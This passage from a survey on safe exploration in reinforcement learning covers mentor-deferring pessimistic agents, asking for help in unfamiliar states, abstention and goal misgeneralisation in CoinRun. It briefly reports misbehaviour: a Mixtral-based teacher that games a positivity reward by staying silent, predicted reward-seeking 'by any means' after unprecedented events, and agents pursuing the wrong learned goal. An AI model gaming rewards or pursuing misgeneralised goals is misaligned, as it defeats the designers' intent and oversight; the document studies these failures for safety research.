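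The proof uses the opposite of the ruin model. Suppose the agent has tried something a hundred times and then stops. Some computable environment fits everything the agent has seen, but would give it the highest possible rewards forever if it tried once more. The agent would fall short of the guarantee in that environment, so an agent with the guarantee must keep trying everything. If one of those things has a fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent will eventually be destroyed. The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found such rewards could safely stop exploring.

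One author remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

An ordinary Bayesian agent can avoid this danger by giving up exploration. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 0.5. A second action pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that it never starts to pay. Trying the second action immediately is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever pay is 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth less than 0.46. The agent never tries again, even if the action begins to pay at step 101.

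Whether such an agent gives up too early depends on its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", which makes an agent nearly certain that departing from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. The agent may then follow that policy indefinitely, however bad it is. The pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented events for a similar reason, but it gives the ruin models little probability and has a mentor who can prove them wrong.

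*Curiosity Killed* also introduces Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it also performs at least as well as its mentor and stops deferring. The researchers tested it on a 10 by 10 grid with reward dispensers and with traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more than the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. But only Mentee's exploration is safe, because it maximises expected reward whenever it acts alone and could still misjudge an unfamiliar action and destroy itself.

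### Objections to the pessimistic agent

The pessimistic agent requires far too much computation to run with a large set of world-models. Cohen suggests approximating it with an adversary that would search for a simple world-model that fits past observations but in which the agent's plan would turn out badly. He also warns that any practical approximation might lose the safety guarantee.

The performance results include no time bounds. The theorem rules out the literal form of Shah's worry, that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might always defer, because the query probability tends to zero for every β below 1. But an agent that deferred for a thousand years first would still satisfy the theorem. Cohen and Hutter would have liked finite bounds, but they explain that traps make regret bounds impossible in fully general environments. An agent that doesn't know which of two doors leads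 to a trap can't be sure of doing nearly as well as one that does.

Shah also compares pessimism to impact measures, which limit an agent's effects without reference to what people value. He doubts that such a method can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. Cohen and Hutter assess usefulness by asking how often people overlook patterns that, given what they have seen, are 99% likely to be real. They hesitantly answer "very often", so they expect an agent with a β of 0.99 to outperform a human mentor by exploiting those patterns. However, the example above needed a β of 0.99995 even after long mentoring, and far fewer useful patterns are that certain.

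The safety guarantee also depends on the mentor never causing the catastrophe. The mentor only has to act safely and doesn't have to recognise every danger. *Curiosity Killed* points out that a supervisor who could spot and block risky actions would interfere less with the agent. But a human may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are too complicated to think of, and might not recognise the danger if the agent began one.

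### Later versions of the idea

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, remove the reward function and apply pessimism to imitation. Their imitator keeps the most probable models of a human demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If one model gives left 70% and right 30%, and another gives each 50%, the imitator goes left 50% of the time, goes right 30% of the time, and asks the demonstrator to choose the remaining 20% of the time.

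The theorem for this agent shows that the cubes of the query probabilities have a finite sum, which gives some information about how fast the queries decline. In a simulation, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible demonstrators. Over roughly 12,000 recommendations, it asked for help about 490 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

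Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, use the fixed-ratio argument to criticise a common way of training language models. Developers train a model to earn reward but penalise it for straying from a base model that predicts human behaviour. Some predictors match the humans until an unprecedented event and then switch to maximising reward by any means. No past data can rule these predictors out, so an ideal Bayesian base model has to give them some weight. After the event, the trained model can therefore maximise reward for only a small penalty, however well the humans behaved. Models that past data can't rule out make the pessimistic agent cautious, but here they keep the penalty for unwanted behaviour small.

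Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher who earned reward when a student's replies sounded positive, using Mixtral as both the student and the base model. The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Staying silent added little further penalty. They propose replacing the base model with the pessimistic imitator, which is very unlikely to give any action more probability than the real demonstrator would, but they leave open how to build a practical version.

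The most recent agent in this line, from Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), keeps the mentor but maximises expected reward instead of using the worst-case rule. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it considers rewards as low as −L possible. Once it has learned to expect rewards near 1, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become less frequent.

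Unlike β, L makes the size of a possible loss matter. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.8 per step, and a new plan would get 1 per step but might bring −L per step forever. If L is 20, the agent accepts the plan when the chance of ruin is below about 1%. If L is 1,000, the chance must be below about 0.02%. But the designers choose L, and the same L applies to every kind of disaster, so it doesn't measure how bad any particular one would be.

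Ebtekar and Cohen consider the 2020 agent needlessly complicated. They also consider its safety bound looser than their own, because it depends on the complexity of the whole environment as well as that of the event. They prove how quickly the new agent catches up with the best of several mentors, which the 2020 paper could not do even for one. However, mentors may be needed for a long time. Under the schedule in the proof, if the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step, the random handovers alone leave a mentor in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

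## Asking for help only in unfamiliar situations

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen suggests which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Heaven or Hell problem. The agent has no familiar option to fall back on and can't go back to try the other action, so it can only guess.

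Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point with two possible worlds. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 each day, and taking action b even once puts the agent in a trap that gives no reward from then on. In the second, the two actions are swapped. Whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the actions on the first day, it has at least an even chance of falling into the trap in one of these worlds. In that world, its expected loss is at least about half of the reward it could have received.

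Learning theorists usually make assumptions that rule out irreversible mistakes. Some reset the agent to its starting point at regular intervals, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to judge the agent only on how well it does from its current state, as in the performance result for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. By that standard, an agent permanently trapped in a terrible state performs perfectly, because no action available to it is better than any other.

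An agent with a mentor can also ask which action to take, but it is hard for the agent to know when it can safely stop asking.

### Payoffs that multiply

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. At each step t, the agent sees an input xₜ, which describes its situation with n numbers, and chooses an action yₜ. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole run:

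P(no catastrophe) = ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps minus its own.

In most learning theory, an agent succeeds if its average loss per step tends to zero. That standard is too weak here. An agent with a 0.1% chance of disaster at each step loses little on average but has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to tend to zero as runs get longer.

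The agent never observes a payoff, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It can only query the mentor, who shows the right action for the present input. To use that answer anywhere else, the agent needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and d(x, x′) is the distance between two inputs, then

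|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

If the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in a similar situation x′, the extra risk is at most L times the distance between x and x′. The 2025 paper gives the example of two X-rays, one showing a 3 mm spot and the other a 3.1 mm spot. A doctor's decision about the first is probably a good guide to the second. But if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, the two cases aren't really similar, and the measure of distance has to put them far apart.

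SafeMDP also used a constant L, which its designer had to supply. This agent never uses L, although its guarantee weakens as L grows. It only needs the distance from the present input to certain past inputs.

### A mentor with no pattern

Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as runs get longer, its worst-case regret tends to 1. This means that in the worst case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. The result holds even if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent knows both L and every input in advance.

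The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of the two available actions is perfectly safe. The other carries a risk that is zero at the edges of the section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle, as steeply as local generalization allows. Both actions are safe at the edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next, and the agent can't use an answer from one section to work out which action is safe in another.

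If there are few sections, the agent can ask once in each. If there are too many, the wrong action is almost harmless. With one section per step and an L of 1, an agent that was wrong every time would still have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. For an agent that makes Q queries, the proof uses about √(QT) sections, which is more than the agent can cover but few enough for its mistakes to add up. The agent is wrong about half the time in the sections it never asks about, and each mistake there carries an average risk of L/(4f). Here is what happens with an L of 1 if the agent makes no mistakes anywhere else:

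| Steps | Queries | Sections | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | 32% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 32 million | 2% |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 10 billion | 0.0004% |

The agent asks more questions in each row, but on a smaller share of steps. To be safe with a mentor like this one, it would have to keep asking at a steady rate forever.

### A mentor the agent can learn

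Most mentors are more predictable. Suppose the mentor goes left for every input below some cut-off and right for every input above it. If the agent sees the mentor go left at 0.5, it can infer that the mentor also goes left for every input below 0.5.

Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class includes every possible combination of actions. For cut-off policies it is 1, because no such policy goes right at the lower of two inputs and left at the higher. For the policies in the impossibility proof, it grows without limit as runs get longer. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the inputs aren't too concentrated in small regions, but this isn't necessary if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure.

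The agent keeps a list of candidate policies and gives each one a weight. At each step it does the following:

1. With a fixed probability p, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws a candidate at random according to the weights and looks at the action this candidate recommends.
3. It finds the nearest stored case in which the mentor took the recommended action. If that case is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer. If not, it takes the recommended action.

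The random questions limit how often the agent is wrong, and the distance check limits how much risk a mistake can add. Suppose the mentor took the recommended action in a stored case at distance δ from the current situation. By local generalization, the action then adds a risk of at most L × δ, even if the mentor would now do something else.

The bounds show how these two limits combine. For a run of a million steps with one-dimensional inputs and an L of 1, Plaut and colleagues' formulas set p to 10% and the threshold to 0.0001, ignoring constants and logarithms. The agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.0001, so its total regret is at most about 0.01. It asks for help about 100,000 times at random and up to 10,000 more times because an input is unfamiliar.

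### How slowly the agent becomes independent

In general, regret scales as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps, this gives:

| Dimensions of the input | Distance threshold | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 370,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks on most steps, and the bound still allows it to be about 52 percentage points more likely than the mentor to cause a catastrophe. Reducing the regret to 0.01 would take 10⁴² steps, and the agent would still ask on a tenth of them. These numbers are so large because familiar cases have to cover the space of inputs. Ten intervals of length 0.1 cover a line from 0 to 1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube takes ten billion cells of that width. These are worst-case bounds, so a real agent might need fewer questions,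 but a camera image has far more than ten dimensions.

Within a single run, the rate of random questions stays constant. The designer chooses p for a given number of steps, T, so the one-dimensional agent above asks a random question about every ten steps until the end. It becomes self-sufficient only in that a designer planning a longer run can choose a lower p. Plaut and colleagues (2025) note that a standard trick removes the need to know T. The agent can restart repeatedly, doubling the planned run length each time, and would then ask less often after each restart.

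The computation is also demanding. The number of candidate policies can reach (41/ε)^d, where d is the VC dimension and ε is 0.0001 in the one-dimensional example. That is 410,000 candidates if d is 1 and about 10⁵⁶ if d is 10.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe without doing anything useful. The 2025 paper considers an agent whose actions determine its next state, possibly irreversibly, and whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and each takes its own actions. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret is T − 1.

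The agent uses much the same method as before, with random questions and a distance check. Nothing in the method pursues reward, but Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent earns nearly as much as the mentor. Because the agent never observes payoffs, they can't affect its behaviour, and its safety guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore use payoffs that represent the chance of moving to particular states. The guarantee then implies that the agent's chance of being in any given group of states is at most R below the mentor's, where R is the catastrophe regret, measured here by adding payoffs instead of multiplying them.

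The agent therefore loses at most R per step by being in worse states than the mentor. If similar states also have similar rewards, it loses at most another R in total by choosing worse actions in them:

reward regret ≤ (T + 1) × R

If R tends to zero as runs get longer, so does the average reward lost per step. With the settings in the 2025 paper, for a run of T steps in n dimensions, R scales as T^(−1/(2n+2)), and both the number of queries and the lost reward scale as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million steps in one dimension, the agent makes about 32,000 queries and loses up to 32,000 of the mentor's total reward, which is at most a million. In ten dimensions, both figures are about 530,000.

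Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent a set of examples before it starts, so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space.

### Copying the mentor without learning the reward

These agents learn what the mentor does, but they may never learn the reward function from it. They can still act by following the mentor, without ruling out any reward function.

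This is an advantage when the true reward is hard to observe, but the agent also copies the mentor's mistakes. A guarantee of doing nearly as well as the mentor is useless if the mentor will eventually cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use such an agent if no reliably safe mentor exists.

The agent also learns only from the mentor's answers, so it doesn't learn from experience as a person might. Someone who recovers from serious food poisoning will probably be more careful about food in future. The 2025 paper mentions this example as something its model leaves out.

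*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) also studies a learner that can't see its rewards, but this learner has a set of candidate reward functions. The paper proves a regret bound that holds whichever candidate is correct, even if the demonstrator isn't optimal. The bound scales as √(T log |R|), where T is the number of rounds and |R| is the number of candidates. With a thousand candidates and a million rounds, that is about 2,600, ignoring constants.

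### An advisor who never enters a trap

Kosoy's agent knows the reward of every state, but it doesn't know where its actions lead or how its mentor (the "advisor") behaves. It has a finite list of hypotheses, each pairing a model of the world with a model of the advisor. Kosoy assumes that the advisor is "sane", meaning it never takes an action that leads into a trap and always has at least some small probability of taking the best long-term action.

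The agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor choose.

Suppose a rescue robot doesn't know whether a staircase will hold its weight. If the stairs are sound, they are the best route, and the advisor takes them 20% of the time. The advisor never takes them if they are unsound. The robot thinks both cases equally likely, so it delegates whenever its plan involves the stairs. If the advisor uses the stairs once, the robot can use them from then on. If the advisor chooses another route 20 times in a row, the probability that the stairs are sound falls to about 1%. The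 robot discards hypotheses whose probability drops below a threshold, so it can also resolve its uncertainty by ruling out that the stairs are sound.

The walker can't draw this conclusion from an unadventurous mentor, because it has no reason to think that its mentor would sometimes take the path if the path were good. Kosoy's robot does have such a reason, because a sane advisor must sometimes take the best action.

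Knowing the reward also lets the agent outperform its advisor. Kosoy proves that the agent approaches the best possible performance even if the advisor usually chooses mediocre actions. If the agent discounts rewards by one part in a million per step, the discount rate contributes a factor of 0.03 to the regret bound, where the maximum regret is 1, and a factor of about 32 to the number of delegations. The regret bound also includes a factor of N^1.5 for N hypotheses. Ten hypotheses raise the bound to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the agent has a much longer future.

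The theorem also requires a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues object that a real agent never sees exactly the same state twice, so they rely on distance instead. Their agent doesn't need a list of possible worlds either, but it isn't guaranteed to outperform its mentor.

### Admitting ignorance

In an earlier paper, *Knows What It Knows* (2008), Li, Littman and Walsh proposed a framework in which a learner must either give an accurate answer or return "I don't know". They designed it for problems where the learner's exploration affects which examples it sees.

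A learner that must never be wrong may have to admit ignorance often. Suppose a drug is safe up to some dose, and there are 1,000 possible cut-offs. The learner can say whether a dose is safe only when every remaining cut-off implies the same answer. Otherwise it admits ignorance and is told the answer. If the doses come up in an unlucky order, each answer eliminates just one cut-off, and the learner may have to admit ignorance 999 times. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can give the answer that most of the remaining cut-offs imply. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most nine mistakes.

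Nine mistakes may be acceptable in a quiz but not in giving drugs to patients. Plaut and colleagues' agent is a compromise between the two learners. It sometimes acts on a wrong prediction, but only where the mentor's past actions limit the harm. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, also combines the two kinds of learner, in an agent that explores for itself and learns from a teacher's demonstrations.

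### Acting without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable, or too expensive to provide for every agent. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent whose only choices are to commit to a policy it has already learned or to abstain. Abstaining is always worth 0, and the agent learns nothing from it. Committing is worth at most 1 but can be arbitrarily bad. The agent knows that committing is worthwhile in one completely familiar situation, and that the value of committing changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation.

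If every input is far away, the agent can't safely find out whether to commit. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, L is 1, and every input is at a distance of 1,000. Under one reward function, committing is always worth 1. Under another, it is worth 1 minus the distance, or −999. Both functions give the same reward in the familiar situation. If the agent commits even once, it may lose 999, and if it never commits, it may miss out on 1,000. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee a small average regret in such cases.

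The agent can do better when inputs at varying distances come from a fixed distribution. It sets a trusted radius of ln T around the familiar situation, where T is the number of rounds (for a million rounds, the radius is about 14), and always abstains outside it. It divides the region inside into small cells and commits in each cell until the results show, after allowing for error, that committing there is harmful. It then abstains in that cell for good.

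Inside the trusted region, the agent gives uncertain situations the benefit of the doubt. If L is 1, a bad decision there lowers its reward by at most about 14, which is small compared with what it can earn in a million rounds. But the agent never learns about situations outside the region. An input at a distance of 20 would fall within the radius only if the run were at least 485 million rounds long, however well the agent had done nearby. Liaw and Plaut suggest that good results in a cell could justify expanding the trusted region around it, much as SafeMDP expands its safe set.

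The model doesn't include permanent traps, because the agent can make up for any single loss if the run is long enough. The model therefore doesn't solve the Heaven or Hell problem.

### Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar

Both the agents that ask and the agent that abstains need an accurate measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike those the agent has learned from). Building such a detector remains a major open problem.

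An agent might detect unfamiliar situations by looking for changes that would be hard to reverse. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a signal that compares how likely a transition is with how likely its reverse would be. In the conditions tested, the signal gave no additional advantage. The paper also warns that failing to detect an unfamiliar situation may allow dangerous behaviour, while false alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns or teach operators to ignore alerts.

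When Plaut and colleagues' agent mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, it only asks an unnecessary question. The opposite mistake is much worse, because the agent may then act in a situation far from any relevant case, and the distance check no longer limits the harm.

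## A learned goal that splits in two: the coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to test how well a learning program performs on levels it was not trained on. The levels vary widely, but the character always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right. The program earns a fixed reward for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A level ends when the character gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

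In these levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" always earn the same reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated the two goals in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by moving the coin to random places after training. Their agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the result in *Goal Misgeneralization*.

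Some variety in training can prevent this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to get coins placed anywhere. But a designer has to realise that the coin's position matters before varying it. Otherwise, the agent itself has to detect that something is different.

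### Asking for help in CoinRun

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent could do this with only imperfect signals in place of the distance measure that the previous section's theory assumes.

The researchers trained a "weak" agent on the ordinary levels and an "expert" agent on levels with the coin in random places. They ran the weak agent on 1,000 levels with random coin positions. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that one step. A run scored 10 if the agent got the coin and 0 otherwise.

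At each step, the weak agent gives every possible action a probability and draws one according to those probabilities. If unfamiliar situations make it less sure what to do, the probabilities should show it. Trinh and colleagues tried five such signals: the probability of the most likely action, the probability of the action drawn, the raw network score behind each of those probabilities, and the entropy of the whole distribution. They used the ordinary levels to set the thresholds for asking. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability was below the 20th percentile of its values on those levels, which made it ask on about 20% of steps. Asking didn't reduce the score, so they compared methods that asked on the same share of steps.

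The agent got more coins with any of the five signals than it did alone, even if it asked for help very rarely. No signal was significantly better than the others. But the agent rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Most of its requests came at the right-hand wall, where the coin had been in training, after it had already gone past the coin. The expert can still guide it back in CoinRun, but asking at the wall would have been useless if running past the coin had been irreversible.

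The researchers then tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns what training observations look like and scores new ones by their distance from the centre of that group. On the raw screen image, it barely beat the five signals, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It worked better on the weak agent's internal representation of the screen, but the requests still had no apparent connection with the coin.

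An agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did significantly better than one using the five signals and about as well as one using the anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests come throughout the level. An agent that asks on 10% of steps has an 88% chance of asking at least once in any given 20 steps, including the 20 around the coin.

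Two controllers trained directly on the levels with moved coins show how much better an agent could do at deciding when the expert should act. Both far outperformed every other method, though a real designer wouldn't have access to those levels. The first controller received the screen as input. It called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The second received only the weak agent's internal representation. It called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges, where a well-judged jump often led to the coin.

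Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. In training, the agent could earn every reward by heading right, so it never needed to tell a coin from the background. This would explain why its uncertainty didn't rise when it encountered a coin. But the evidence is indirect. Langosco and colleagues found that their own agent missed relocated coins slightly less often than it would have if the coins had been invisible, so its network may have encoded some information about the coin.

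To find a better method, the same group later compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back, in 19 environments (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*). No method was consistently the best, and all fell well short of a controller trained on the test conditions. The researchers had to choose each method's settings without access to the expert or the new environments, so they simulated the problem, using a poorly trained agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. This worked well enough that they blame the remaining gap on the simplicity of the decision rules they considered.

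### Why an agent with one goal has no caution to relax

The conservative agents in the earlier sections all start with at least two possible reward functions or world-models, but the CoinRun agent has no such list. It has a trained network that turns screen images into actions, and those actions happen to suit the goal of going right.

Suppose a designer rebuilt the agent as a planner with "go right" as its only reward function. Worst-case planning, minimax regret and expected value would then all pick the same plan, because there is only one reward function to judge plans by. The value of information about the reward would be zero, since no answer could change a probability that is already 1. The agent would run past the coin however pessimistic its decision rule was. The ambiguity exists in the training data, but the agent can't be cautious about it, or ask a useful question about it, until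 something represents the second goal.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats this as a problem in its own right. It calls the problem inductive ambiguity identification, a name from an earlier MIRI agenda. The aim is a system that recognises when its training data leaves the right answer open, and that questions a person only when necessary.

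They illustrate this with a parable about a neural network that the US Army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so it had learned to measure brightness. A better system would detect that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks under cloud, and would ask how to classify one.

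A learner that holds both hypotheses can do this easily. Under the "Knows What It Knows" framework from the previous section, it would ask for a label as soon as it saw an American tank in sunshine, because the two hypotheses predict different labels. An active learner could go further and pick out such a picture for a person to label. Taylor and colleagues point out that the hard part is having the right hypotheses to begin with. A Bayesian classifier becomes uncertain about the sunlit American tank only if it has a variable for how much brightness matters. Neural networks don't identify ambiguities by default and tend to be overconfident. Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, but that isn't good enough if a single mistake could be disastrous.

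Without such a mechanism, the agent's training determines which goal it pursues, and the result can be hard to predict. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more. They trained agents to reach an object such as a red cross, sometimes added a second stage of training with another object, and then offered the agents pairs of objects in new mazes. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage didn't reward.

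The agents' preferences in that study were also surprisingly consistent, given that nothing in training had required this. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a single score, and in about 90% of held-out pairs these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. An agent with such stable preferences may show little uncertainty when its goal and the designer's would lead to different actions, which would make its action probabilities a poor warning signal. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. A designer could use it to anticipate a second goal that the agent itself doesn't represent.

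### Constructing the rival goals

Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of Aligned AI, has tried to make the agent produce the rival goals itself. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, he uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the features that define a goal stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation means extending the goal to the new situation. Physicists did something similar with energy. The concept changed with relativity, but the new version clearly continued the old one. A concept can have one natural successor or several.

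Finding the candidates is difficult because the training data fits too many of them. In Armstrong's example, each picture shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could classify the pictures equally well using the upper left curve of one zero, or hundreds of other details. If the program then sees unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it can tell that the top and bottom digits are the features that no longer match. This narrows down what the program needs to ask, though it still doesn't know which digit matters.

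*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to the game with an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). The agent first trains on ordinary levels and records which situations earn a reward. It then explores 50 levels in which the coin has been moved. It mostly heads right, receives no reward, and saves images from the first 50 steps. ACE compares the two sets of data and produces two candidate reward functions, which turn out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

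From there, the agent can do one of two things. A "prudent" agent maximises the average of the two candidates. Alternatively, the agent can show a person two images, one that scores highly under each candidate, and the person picks the one that shows success. The agent then trains for 100,000 steps on the chosen reward function. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the first row, in percentage points |
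|---|---|---|
| Always runs or jumps right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with one human judgement | 71.70% | 16.20 |

A raw score can mislead because, as the first row shows, an agent that knows nothing about coins still bumps into more than half of them. The agents' behaviour is more revealing. In one level, both the standard agent and the ACE agent jumped over the coin, but the ACE agent went back for it while the standard agent stayed at the wall, jumping up and down.

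One human judgement improved the result by about 6.3 percentage points over pursuing both goals. The person could judge at a glance because both goals are visible on the screen. A choice between two readings of "fairness" would be harder to show in a pair of pictures. The agent also has to explore the new levels before it can ask, which is harmless in a game but wouldn't be for a robot whose first mistake might be irreversible.

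The people who developed ACE also measured its results. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, the company's other co-founder, wrote the paper with three researchers from other institutions. ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it generates the two candidates, so outsiders can't reproduce the experiment from the paper alone. The comparison also lacks an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels. Its results would show how many of the 28% of coins that ACE missed could realistically have been reached.

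Kahn (2023) reported the company's figures in the *Fortune* article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough* and added that the breakthrough still had to hold up in real-world testing. Kahn describes ACE as testing for itself which goal best fits the new data. In the paper, however, the 72% score depends on a person choosing the goal, and Armstrong and colleagues leave automatic selection to future work.

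### Pursuing both goals at once

An agent with two candidate reward functions and nobody to ask can try to satisfy both. The prudent agent maximizes the plain average of the two rewards, which works in CoinRun because the goals rarely compete. A run that reaches both the coin and the right-hand end of the level gets an average reward of 1, and a run that reaches only one gets 0.5.

If the goals compete for the same resources, the average can neglect one of them completely. In the interview with AXRP, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms instead:

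log R₁ + log R₂

Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between two goals, and each unit spent on a goal earns 1 under that goal. With natural logarithms, the two rules compare as follows.

| Effort on goal 1 | Effort on goal 2 | R₁ + R₂ | log R₁ + log R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −∞ |
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 6.80 |
| 70 | 30 | 100 | 7.65 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 7.82 |

The plain sum is 100 however the agent divides its effort, so the agent loses nothing by abandoning one goal. The sum of logarithms is highest at an even split. If x is the effort on goal 1, the slope of log x + log(100 − x) is 1/x − 1/(100 − x), which is zero only when x is 50. The logarithm has diminishing returns, so at 90 and 10, moving one unit to the neglected goal gains 0.095 on that side and loses only 0.011 on the other.

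The mix also doesn't depend on the units each reward is measured in. If goal 2 earned 1,000 per unit of effort, maximizing the plain sum would put all the effort into goal 2, but maximizing the sum of logarithms would still split it evenly. Reward units also affect a worst-case planner. If goal 2 earned only 0.1 per unit of effort, the planner would put 91 of the 100 units of effort into goal 2 to make the two rewards equal.

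Like worst-case planning, though, the mix depends on where the designer sets the zero point for rewards. If goal 2 starts with a reward of 20 before the agent does anything, the best split becomes 60 units for goal 1 and 40 for goal 2. And when rewards are only ever 0 or 1, as in CoinRun, every run that misses either goal scores minus infinity, so a near miss scores the same as a complete failure. The prudent agent's result is therefore no evidence for the logarithmic version.

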